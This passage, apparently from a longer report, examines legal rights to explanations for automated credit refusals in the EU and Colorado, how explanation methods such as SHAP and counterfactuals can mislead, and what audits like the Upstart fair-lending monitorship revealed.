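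Much depends on what counts as "drawing strongly" on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A lender that has an employee glance at each file could argue that its decisions are not automated, and applicants cannot easily check how long the employee spent on theirs.

### Trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case

In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract that cost 10 euros a month, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The firm challenged the order in court and lost, but still gave her no further substantive information. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce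 the ruling, but it refused because it thought the firm had already done enough.

The EU court held that the applicant is entitled to know the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this, because she could not understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in a person's data would have changed the decision. For Teresa it might read "with a card balance under $600, you would have passed", which is much more useful to her than "amounts owed".

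Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Under the court's ruling, a firm can still argue that an explanation would expose a secret, but it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a secret is involved.

This arrangement is sensible because the authority can read material that the applicant cannot, but it is slow. The woman had won before an authority and a court, and she still had to keep litigating over a 10-euro phone plan. Few people would do that, and an explanation that arrives years later can't help anyone get the original loan.

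### The new Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, gives applicants a right to an explanation whenever a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. The right applies even if an employee also looks at the file, so the applicant doesn't have to show that the decision was fully automated. She can ask for a clear account of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

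The lender must tell the applicant that these rights exist, but it is up to her to use them. The lender also carries out the review itself. National authorities supervise lenders under each country's version of the directive, and each country must offer a way to settle disputes out of court, so how well this works will probably vary a lot between countries.

What counts as a clear explanation is still unsettled. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical explanations often fail the people who receive them. Software might tell a 55-year-old applicant that her age contributed 40 percent towards her rejection, or that she would have passed at 50. She can't become younger, and neither statement explains why a lender is allowed to count her age against her. Górski wants lenders to justify a decision by legal and social standards, as a judge does,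 instead of only explaining how the model reached it.

A justification would give an applicant something to contest, and the directive supplies a standard for contesting it, since it limits lenders to relevant and proportionate information about a person's finances. But a lender can write a plausible justification for almost any refusal after the fact. The US rule guards against this by requiring lenders to state the factors they really used. It would be best for applicants to receive both a justification and the actual factors, but neither legal system clearly gives them both.

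### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring, seriously affects someone. That person can ask the company using the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Article 86 of the AI Act probably adds nothing for most consumer loans. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that credit scoring therefore falls under the Consumer Credit Directive. But the directive excludes mortgages and most loans above 100,000 euros, and the GDPR's right covers only automated decisions. Article 86 could still help someone whose mortgage application was rejected by a bank employee based on an AI system's recommendation.

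The article's original start date was August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would delay the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86 itself. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether a borrower can rely on Article 86 before the postponed rules apply.

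### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes its replacement as narrower. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks must tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A federal notice names up to about four factors. A list of all the data could reveal an error in something that was not a principal reason, though most people would find it hard to check a list of several hundred items.

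Colorado's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and set out when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The federal Regulation B does not count action over a borrower's default or late payment as adverse action, so a borrower who has fallen behind has no right under ECOA to know why software refused her a payment plan. She is also among the borrowers with the most to lose from antagonizing the lender.

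Colorado's rules also cover the employee who only glances at the file. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the rules presume a score influenced a decision if a person saw it before deciding. An employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the reviewer considered, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree. If the rule works the same way for lenders, the company has to prove that its human review was real, using evidence that only it has.

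Enforcement may be lenient at first. The state attorney general's office said in October that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months. Borrowers worry instead that lenient enforcement will let lenders ignore the rules, as payday lenders in Austin ignored that city's limits for four months until enforcement began.

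### The rights side by side

| Law | Who must ask | What the applicant receives | What she can contest | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Nobody, unless the lender offers reasons only on request | The principal reasons | Missing or false reasons, and discrimination | Federal regulators, and applicants in court |
| FCRA | Nobody for the notice; the applicant for her file | The report's supplier, any score used and its main factors, a free copy of the file | Errors in the file | Mostly regulators for notices; also applicants in court for disputes |
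| GDPR | The applicant | How the company used her data to reach the result | The automated decision itself | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The applicant | An explanation of the credit assessment | The assessment and the refusal, before the lender | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements | Nothing further under this article | National authorities |
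| Colorado | Nobody for the notice; the applicant for human review | Word that the lender used AI, and the data behind a refusal | Inaccurate data, and often the decision | The state attorney general |

### Whether applicants use these rights

There is little direct evidence on the right to reasons for a credit refusal, which is surprising because US lenders have had to give reasons for half a century. The field trials of cost disclosure did not test refusal notices.

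The most useful related evidence is about errors in credit files. In a Federal Trade Commission study reported in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About 26 percent found a potentially important error, and roughly four fifths of those people got their report changed after disputing it. For about 5 percent of all participants, the correction raised their score enough to put them in a better risk category. The right to dispute a file can therefore help people who use it. But these participants had expert help, and an applicant with only a notice would presumably find fewer errors.

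Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested emails that reminded student loan borrowers they could look up their FICO score for free. Borrowers who got the emails became slightly less likely to fall behind on their debts, and their average score rose by less than a point. This suggests that including the score in an FCRA notice might help a little, although these borrowers had not just been refused credit.

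Binns and colleagues studied how people judge explanations in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), using invented cases that included a loan refusal. The style of explanation affected people's views of a decision's fairness mainly when they could compare several styles, but a real applicant sees only one. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether a better explanation would lead anyone to dispute a refusal.

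Whether applicants have to request an explanation may matter more than how it is worded. Suppose a lender refuses 50 people because of errors in their records. If the lender sends everyone it refuses a notice that points to the faulty record, and a fifth of the 50 dispute it, 10 people challenge the error. If applicants must request an explanation and a tenth of the 50 do, at most 5 can challenge the error, however good the explanation is. These shares are invented, but the UK savings trials suggest that even small obstacles deter many people. On this reasoning, EU lenders should send an explanation to everyone they refuse, with a review request already filled in.

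The new laws offer a chance to find out. Researchers could compare disputes and reversed refusals in Colorado with those in neighboring states before and after January 2027, much as Wang and Burke did for the Texas form. In Europe, regulators could require lenders to report how many applicants they refuse, how many of them ask for an explanation or a review, and how many reviews end in a loan. If almost nobody asks, the quality of the explanations will matter little. If many ask and lenders reverse almost no refusals, either the original decisions were sound or the reviews are a formality, and someone would have to examine the files to tell which.

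## How explanations of credit models are made and where they mislead

A lender that scores applicants by adding up points can find its reasons for a refusal by checking where the applicant lost points. Many newer models have no fixed list of points to check. In a random forest, for example, a short credit history may matter a lot for someone with a credit card near its limit and hardly at all for someone else. Lenders that use such models usually run a second program to estimate which inputs led to a refusal. Because there are several methods for doing this, two competent analysts can honestly report different reasons for the same refusal.

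### Dividing a risk estimate among its inputs

One popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In a credit model, the inputs take the place of the people. The amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference applicant. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give a formula that amounts to this for the share of input j:

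φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the predicted risk when we fill in the applicant's own values only for the inputs in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The second is the change in the prediction when we add j to the group. The Shapley value is therefore an input's average contribution over all possible orders.

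Suppose a model has two inputs, income and card use, and predicts a 0.10 chance of default for the average applicant. With Teresa's income and average card use, the prediction is 0.16. With her card use and average income, it is 0.14. With both of her values, it is 0.30, and the lender refuses her.

| Order of adding | Income adds | Card use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 |
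| Card use first | 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The shares add up to 0.20, the whole difference between Teresa and the average applicant, and income comes out as the main reason. But on their own, her income adds only 0.06 and her card use 0.04. The other 0.10 appears only when the two occur together, and the Shapley value splits it equally, although nothing in the model shows that an equal split is right.

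The split follows from four rules that Shapley set. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable inputs must get equal shares, an input that never changes the result must get nothing, and the shares for two models added together must be the sum of the shares for each. Only one formula satisfies all four, which is a good reason to prefer it to an improvised one. However, the number of predictions it requires doubles with each added input. Two inputs require four predictions, ten require 1,024, and a few hundred would require more than any computer could make, so the software takes shortcuts or estimates the answer.

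### Compared with whom?

The lender could instead compare Teresa with the average approved applicant, whose predicted risk is 0.05. Substituting Teresa's income raises this to 0.08, substituting her card use raises it to 0.15, and substituting both gives 0.30 as before. Income adds 0.03 if it is substituted first and 0.15 if second, so its share is the average, 0.09. Card use adds 0.10 if first and 0.22 if second, so its share is 0.16.

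So Teresa's main reason for refusal has changed from income to card use, although the model and her details are the same. One calculation explains why she looks riskier than a typical applicant, and the other why she looks riskier than the people who got loans. I find the comparison with approved applicants more natural in a refusal letter, but the official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare her either with all applicants or with those who only just passed.

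When a model has several hundred inputs and the notice has room for about four reasons, the choice of which reference group an applicant is compared with can determine whether a reason appears. A lender that tried several groups could pick the most convenient reasons without stating anything false. Requiring lenders to choose a reference group in advance and record the choice would prevent most of this and would take little effort.

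Analysts also have to decide how to handle the inputs they leave out. In the example, the software replaces each one with the reference applicant's value. The version Popoola and Sheppard describe instead averages the model's predictions over people who share the inputs already included. This averaging can attribute part of a prediction to an input that the model never uses.

For example, take a model whose only input is card use, and which predicts a risk of 0.30 for heavy users and 0.10 for everyone else. Half of all applicants are heavy users, so the average prediction is 0.20. Among applicants with short credit histories, 80 percent are heavy users, so their average is 0.26. Suppose Teresa has a short history and a nearly full card. Her predicted risk is 0.10 above the average, and this method attributes 0.03 of that to her history and 0.07 to her card. A notice that cited her credit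 history would be wrong under US law, because the model did not use it.

### Changes that would have led to approval

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have passed with a card balance under $600", which avoid dividing the blame for a rejection among the factors in an application. A program tries altered versions of the application to find one that passes with as little change as possible. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model, and most people can understand the result.

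The difficulty is that many such statements are usually true at once. Suppose a lender requires 100 points and Teresa has 92. She would gain a point for every $100 less on her card, every $1,000 more in income and every three months of additional credit history, and a college degree would be worth 8 points. She would therefore have passed with any of these changes:

- a card balance of $600 instead of $1,400
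- $8,000 more in yearly income
- two more years of credit history
- a college degree
- a balance $400 lower and an income $4,000 higher

The program must find the smallest change, but dollars of debt and years of credit history have no natural common scale. One common solution is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If card balances typically vary by $2,000 and incomes by $30,000, then $800 of debt is 0.40 of the usual variation and $8,000 of income is 0.27. Teresa would therefore receive the advice to earn $8,000 more a year, which is far harder for an hourly worker at a dental clinic than paying off $800 once.

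*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) criticizes the idea that the spread of the data can show how hard a change is. Among the other assumptions it identifies is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. Teresa might earn $8,000 more by changing jobs, but if the model also rewards time with the same employer, she could lose 3 points for the move and end up at 97. Another assumption is that the model will stay the same. By the time Teresa has paid off $800, the lender may have replaced the model. A lender could remove that risk by promising to honor the stated change for, say, six months.

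The lender normally makes all these choices without knowing how easily Teresa could get a raise or pay down her card. To give advice that suits her, it would have to ask for many more details about her life, which she may not want to share. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because explanations meant to respect people's autonomy would require more intrusion into their lives. Sending several different options and letting her choose is a reasonable compromise, though it makes the letter longer.

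The same paper notes that counterfactual explanations, like the principal reasons that US law has long required, highlight some features and withhold others. Lenders could therefore choose which features to disclose well before machine learning. The main change is the number of features they can choose from.

### Advice and grounds for a complaint

A counterfactual explanation that helps someone get their next loan is often useless for challenging the last refusal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that good advice concerns things a person can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't. An applicant who is told "You would have passed if you had been born here" can't act on it, but has very strong grounds for a complaint.

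A self-interested lender would send the advice. Huang and Grote therefore argue that an applicant should be able to rely on any true counterfactual about a forbidden factor, even if a smaller change to something else would also have led to approval. But checking for all such counterfactuals is a lot of work, because protected traits have to be checked both alone and in combination. A model might treat women and immigrants fairly on average and still refuse someone because she is an immigrant woman. Five protected traits require 31 checks, and ten require 1,023.

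For most US lenders, this check would also find very little. The law bars them from using traits such as race and national origin, so their models have no such input to change. An applicant would have to show that a permitted input stands in for a forbidden one. Huang and Grote discuss the similar case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. Even if he could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his condition caused the result and had little bearing on the work.

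Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in the data. If Teresa's file contains another woman's unpaid bill, she would find out only if the program happened to select that bill, rather than her card balance, as the thing to change. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants the record and asking whether it is correct, which is cheaper and more reliable. Colorado's new law comes close to requiring this.

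For other problems, Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information about other people. The proposal takes the choice of counterfactual away from the lender. It also makes explanations much more expensive, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

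### What an explanation can prove about one refusal

Suppose a lender refuses Teresa credit, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that it would have approved her if her card balance had been $1,390 instead of $1,400. She reasonably argues that two people this similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake might be approving the person with $1,390 rather than refusing Teresa.

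This is the simplest case of a result that Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) proved in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They call a decision wrong if the lender would have decided differently had it known the applicant's true data and the true chance of repayment for people with that data. They find that common explanation methods, even combined with sound common sense, can reveal only that the model makes an error somewhere among applicants with similar data, not that a particular decision was wrong.

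They reach the same conclusion about two other methods. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's predictions for invented applicants who resemble the real one. If it shows that a higher income would raise Teresa's predicted risk, and this can't be right, then some prediction near hers is wrong. But the error may be too small to matter, as when the model predicts 0.30 instead of 0.29 and the lender refuses everyone above 0.20. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost guarantee the same decision for similar applicants, such as a nearly full card and less than a year of credit history. If those facts conflict with good reasons for approval, this shows at best that the model gets the decision wrong for someone similar. The researchers think a version of the Shapley value would be even weaker, because it relies on predictions for people quite unlike the applicant.

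They suggest three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision, two of which are fairly familiar. An applicant can show that her data was wrong and that the model would have approved her with the right data, or she can bring new facts that the model had no way to consider. For example, Teresa might have a relative who has agreed in writing to cover missed payments.

The other is disagreement among equally good models. Chance plays a part in training, so a lender could easily have ended up with a different model that is just as accurate overall. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse Teresa while 40 approve her. If she deserves approval by the lender's own standard, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 40 are wrong. A lender that picked one at random therefore had at least a 40 percent chance of getting her case wrong. That seems a strong reason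 for a second look at her refusal, though it isn't quite the same as a 40 percent chance that the refusal was wrong. Agreement is less informative, because all 100 models could share the same mistake.

The result weakens the idea that an explanation lets applicants prove their case, but it applies only to mistaken predictions. If an explanation reveals that a lender used something the law forbids, the applicant can object whether or not the prediction was accurate. Huang and Grote also set a lower standard: they count an explanation as useful if it raises enough doubt to start a review. I think this is the right standard for a refusal letter, as long as someone competent then carries out the review.

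### Simpler models are easier to explain

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which models could have produced it. By this standard, counterfactual explanations are uninformative when the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree.

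If Teresa learns that she would have passed with a balance of $600, she will assume that $500 would have been fine too, but a sufficiently flexible model could still reject her at $500. If the lender builds the model so that a lower balance can never raise the predicted risk, her assumption is correct for every balance below $600.

Some lenders already impose such constraints to make their models easier to describe. They may lose some accuracy, because real relationships do not always run in one direction. Freiesleben and colleagues cite very high incomes, which may come with irregular earnings. For most inputs in consumer credit the loss is probably small, and lenders could measure it before adopting a constraint.

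### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved for a particular applicant. Faithfulness is hard to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs the explanation names and checks how much of the prediction remains. Another removes those inputs and checks how far the prediction falls.

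Suppose Teresa's predicted risk is 0.30 and depends on her income, her time in her job and her card use. Income and time in the job carry much the same information. If we keep only her income and use reference values for the rest, the prediction is 0.22. If we keep only her card use, it is 0.16, so by this test income explains the prediction better. If we instead remove her income, the prediction only falls to 0.29, because her time in the job carries much of the same information. If we remove her card use, it falls to 0.23, so by this second test card use explains the prediction better.

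Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is correct in general, and that the choice between them must depend on what the explanation is for. In this example, someone who wants to qualify next time should use the removal test, because fixing her card use would lower her risk far more than a higher income would. The researchers also examine a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons on refusal notices, which ranks possible sets of reasons by a form of Shapley value. They find that the purpose and rules of the notice support some of the bank's choices but do not settle others.

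These disagreements arise among people trying to be accurate, but Popoola and Sheppard also cite research showing that a company can make the explanations of a discriminatory model look harmless.

### FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools

The best evidence in favor of explanation tools comes from tests by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested seven companies' tools and several free ones. The companies applied their tools to the same set of credit models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The team built these models on real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

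Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the team looked for indirect evidence that a tool had identified them. If a tool has correctly identified the features behind a refusal, other applicants with similar values for those features should tend to be refused too. Improving those features should also lower the predicted risk more than improving randomly chosen features or features closely correlated with the identified ones.

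Some tools passed both checks reliably, even on complex models, while others did no better than random choice. A lender using one of the weak tools could send thousands of notices with more or less arbitrary reasons, and the recipients would have no way to tell.

The good tools also tended to agree with one another. Most of their disagreements on complex models concerned closely related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 or 90 days late, and disappeared once the team grouped these inputs. This is reassuring for refusal notices because they usually describe broad categories. The gap between good and bad tools was wider for complex models, so the choice of tool matters most for the models that applicants are least able to check.

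Some tools could also identify the features behind differences between racial groups and explain how a model's behavior changed when the team applied it to data from a later period. Both are useful to regulators and to a lender's risk managers. But knowing which features caused a disparity did not make it easy to fix. Dropping the few features that contributed most to it hardly improved fairness and made the models much less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models did considerably better.

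The tests have important limits. The credit bureau hid the names of some features, so the team couldn't check how well lenders would turn a tool's output into the reasons on a notice. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and beating random choice is a low bar. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard center were among the funders, though the finding that several commercial tools did no better than chance doesn't seem to particularly favor the industry. The tools have probably changed since 2023, but a regulator could run the same checks on current ones. Requiring lenders to pass these checks would improve the accuracy of refusal notices more than another rule about wording would.

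### Faithful reasons and good reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show whether the lender should have made the decision that way. Suppose the platform's model lowers Teresa's score because dental assistants in its data defaulted more often. "Your occupation" is then the faithful reason, but a justification would have to explain why it is acceptable to judge her by how other dental assistants repaid their loans. A lender can also give a respectable justification, such as low income, that was not its real reason.

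Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. He argues that we don't ask a judge which neurons fired during a trial, yet technical explanations of a credit model often give applicants that kind of information. A judge who relies on an expert witness must still give reasons in the ruling, not just mention that an expert gave an opinion. He thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

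The comparison with judges is helpful, but a judge's written reasons carry weight partly because a higher court can examine the evidence and overturn the ruling. A bank's justification has no such check unless someone outside the bank can examine the model. Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Justifications would then be easy to produce, and a well-written letter would be even weaker evidence that the bank had a good reason.

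Kolářová and Schmude (2026) also argue, in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, that people cannot contest a decision without knowing its rationale, however transparent the system is. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars found explanations from current methods hard to understand, short on information and not well suited to exercising legal rights, though their views ranged from skepticism to optimism.

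Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, add that different areas of European law require different things of an explanation. They conclude that current methods don't fully meet any of these requirements, and that the accuracy of the explanations is a particular weakness. This is a reason not to give up on faithful explanations in favor of justifications, because a lender has to know what its model did before it can honestly defend the decision.

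The two also need different evidence. Someone with access to the model can check whether occupation lowered Teresa's chances by changing her occupation and comparing the results. To check whether the lender had good grounds for using occupation, they would need to know whether dental assistants default more often than people with similar incomes and credit histories, and whether another input would predict repayment as well with less harm to protected groups. They would need the records of thousands of other borrowers to answer those questions, because neither Teresa's file nor any explanation of her refusal contains enough information.

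## What audits of lending models can detect

An auditor can use records that Teresa lacks to check whether a different model would treat groups of people better. But a model with hundreds of inputs is too complicated for anyone to understand fully, so auditors rely on summaries and tests that leave most of it out. Economists have worked out how much a well-chosen summary can reveal. In a three-year audit of Upstart, the auditor found a problem and the company rejected the remedy.

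### A regulator who sees only a summary

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner and colleagues model a lender and a regulator who want different things. The lender has data x on each applicant and chooses a function f that turns the data into a prediction f(x) of repayment. The outcome y is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. The lender only wants accuracy, so it prefers the function that minimizes the average squared error, E[(y − f(x))²]. The regulator may also dislike gaps between groups, in which case it wants to minimize

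E[(y − f(x))²] + λ × (average prediction for the majority − average prediction for the minority).

Here λ is the weight the regulator puts on narrowing the gap relative to accuracy. The lender's ideal function is f_L, and the regulator's is f_R.

The regulator sees only a summary of the lending model f: the weights in a linear regression, which is the weighted sum of a few chosen variables that comes closest to the model's predictions. The summary might show that the model predicts a repayment chance 20 percentage points higher for people who have never paid late. Many different models would have the same summary.

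The regulator can either allow only simple models, which use a few variables and which it can read and dictate completely, or allow any model whose summary has the weights it demands. Under the second policy, the lender complies on the variables in the summary and does what it likes with everything the summary leaves out.

Suppose the most accurate model starts at a 60 percent chance of repayment. It adds 20 points for never having paid late, 10 for a low card balance and 10 for a college degree. Among both majority and minority applicants, half have never paid late and half have a low balance, but 50 percent of majority applicants have degrees, compared with 30 percent of minority applicants. The groups are equal in size, and the three facts are otherwise unrelated. The average prediction is then 2 points lower for the minority, entirely because fewer of them have degrees. The regulator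 wants to close this gap and can put only one variable in its summary.

| Rule | Gap in average prediction | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 points | 0 |
| Any model, with a summary of payment history | 2 points | 0 |
| Any model, with a summary of degrees | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Simple model using payment history only | 0 | 0.0049 |

Payment history affects the predictions most, so it is the best single description of how the model behaves on average. But a regulator who controls only the weight on payment history cannot reduce the gap. With a summary of degrees, the regulator can set the effect of a degree to zero and let the lender keep using the other two facts.

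### When full transparency is best

The researchers prove that, for disagreements of this kind, allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when

min E[(f_L − f_R − β·x_S)²] < min E[(f_R − β·x_T)²].

Here x_S stands for the variables in the summary, x_T for those in the simple model, and β for the weights that minimize each side. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the summary does not capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model cannot express.

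In the example, the whole disagreement is about degrees, so a summary of degrees makes the left side zero. The right side is 0.0025, because the simple model leaves out card balances. Full transparency is best in the opposite case, when the disagreement is harder to summarize than the regulator's ideal model. That could happen if hundreds of inputs each had a slight link to race, so that no short list captured the disagreement, while a handful of facts predicted repayment almost as well as all the data.

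The regulator can use the same formula to choose which summary to ask for, since the best one makes the left side as small as possible. If the concern is a gap between groups, the summary should use the variables that best predict an applicant's group, even if they predict repayment poorly. This works even if the lender's model doesn't use race, but the regulator has to know or estimate each applicant's race.

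Some differences in aims between a regulator and a lender don't require restricting the lender's model. A regulator may care more than the lender does about rural borrowers, while both want the most accurate prediction for each person. A flexible model already gives the regulator those predictions. A simple model could create a conflict, because the weights that fit the average applicant may fit rural applicants badly.

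### The credit-bureau test

Blattner and colleagues then tried these policies on the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on 80 percent of the files and tested them on the rest. The simulated lender used 518 variables to predict whether a cardholder would default within two years, and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 percent. Its model used boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The summaries and the simple models had five variables each. The researchers used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a minority.

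| Rule | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The general summary used the variables that best describe repayment, and mostly reflected past missed payments. The targeted summary used variables that are more closely related to access to credit, such as a person's average card limit and whether they tend to pay off the card in full.

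According to the paper's introduction, a very simple model cuts the gap by only 1.0 point, but the results table shows the gap falling *to* 1.0 point. Simple models therefore do much better on fairness than the introduction suggests, and their main weakness is accuracy.

A model whose only input was a commercial credit score had the same error, 0.1031, as the complex model with a targeted summary. Closing the approval gap therefore eliminated the complex model's accuracy advantage over an off-the-shelf score, although the researchers don't report what approval gap that score would produce. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, so the simple models did badly mostly because they had only five variables. Complex models still did better when the researchers allowed ten or twenty variables.

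In another test, the regulator was concerned about losses in a recession. The choice of summary hardly mattered, because past trouble with debt predicted both ordinary defaults and defaults in a recession. The general summary cut the error in a recession from 0.1778 to 0.1564, and the targeted one cut it to 0.1555. Targeting should matter most when the regulator's concern has little to do with what drives the model's predictions.

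### What the model takes for granted

The regulator in this theory knows how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap and understands the data as well as the lender does. It can also work out its own ideal model and use it to derive the weights to demand. A regulator with these abilities could almost build the lender's model itself.

The theory also assumes that the regulator pursues its stated aims, and that the lender wants only accuracy, always obeys, and doesn't replace the model after the audit. A lender that wanted to exclude a certain group could do so through the variables the summary omits, and the regulator would catch this only if it had suspected that particular conflict. The paper suggests that regulators could also fine lenders once loans go bad, but notes that it is hard to tell a bad choice from bad luck from results alone.

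### The agreement with Upstart

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, published a study concluding that lenders such as Upstart charged graduates of some minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this conclusion. That same month, a group of senators asked six companies, including Upstart, how they used education data, according to a review published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

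Upstart then changed its model before any outside testing began. It started grouping colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to the same minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earned 10 percent more than the average for such colleges, the model treated the college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges.

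On December 1, 2020, Upstart signed a contract with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) made the law firm Relman Colfax an independent monitor of Upstart's model, assisted by statistical and machine-learning consultants. Upstart had to supply the data the tests required. It also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time, and the two groups promised not to sue over its lending while the agreement lasted.

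Nobody could go to court to make Upstart follow the monitor's recommendations. If Upstart refused one, the groups could end the agreement and would then be free to sue over the lending itself. The monitor decided the final wording of its reports, but it could not publish Upstart's specific test results or trade secrets, so the public can learn that a gap passed a certain threshold but not how large it was.

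### What the monitor could see

Four public reports examine Upstart's lending model. The second, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), explains how the system worked. A machine-learning model predicted how likely an applicant was to default or repay early, and a pricing program turned these predictions into an interest rate. Upstart refused anyone whose rate was above the maximum at every bank willing to consider them. A bank with a low maximum would therefore refuse more people, so the same model could produce a gap in approvals at one bank and a gap in prices at another.

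The monitor had far more access than the regulator in the economists' theory. It built a working copy of the prediction model, retrained it with different inputs, and tested promising versions on Upstart's own systems. It used Upstart's estimates of each applicant's race, which were based on surname and location. An applicant estimated to be equally likely to be Black or white was given half weight in each group.

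However, in its early tests for proxies, the monitor saw generic labels instead of names for most inputs. It did not examine Upstart's marketing or loan servicing, and it left out applicants who failed every bank's basic requirements. The safeguards for confidential data also made the work much slower than an internal review or a regulator's examination would have been.

### Approval gaps and proxies

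The monitor measured gaps by dividing each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. For example, if a lender approves 44 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.88. The monitor considered any ratio below 0.90 serious enough to justify a search for a better model. The ratio for Black applicants stayed below 0.90 from early 2021 through early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold.

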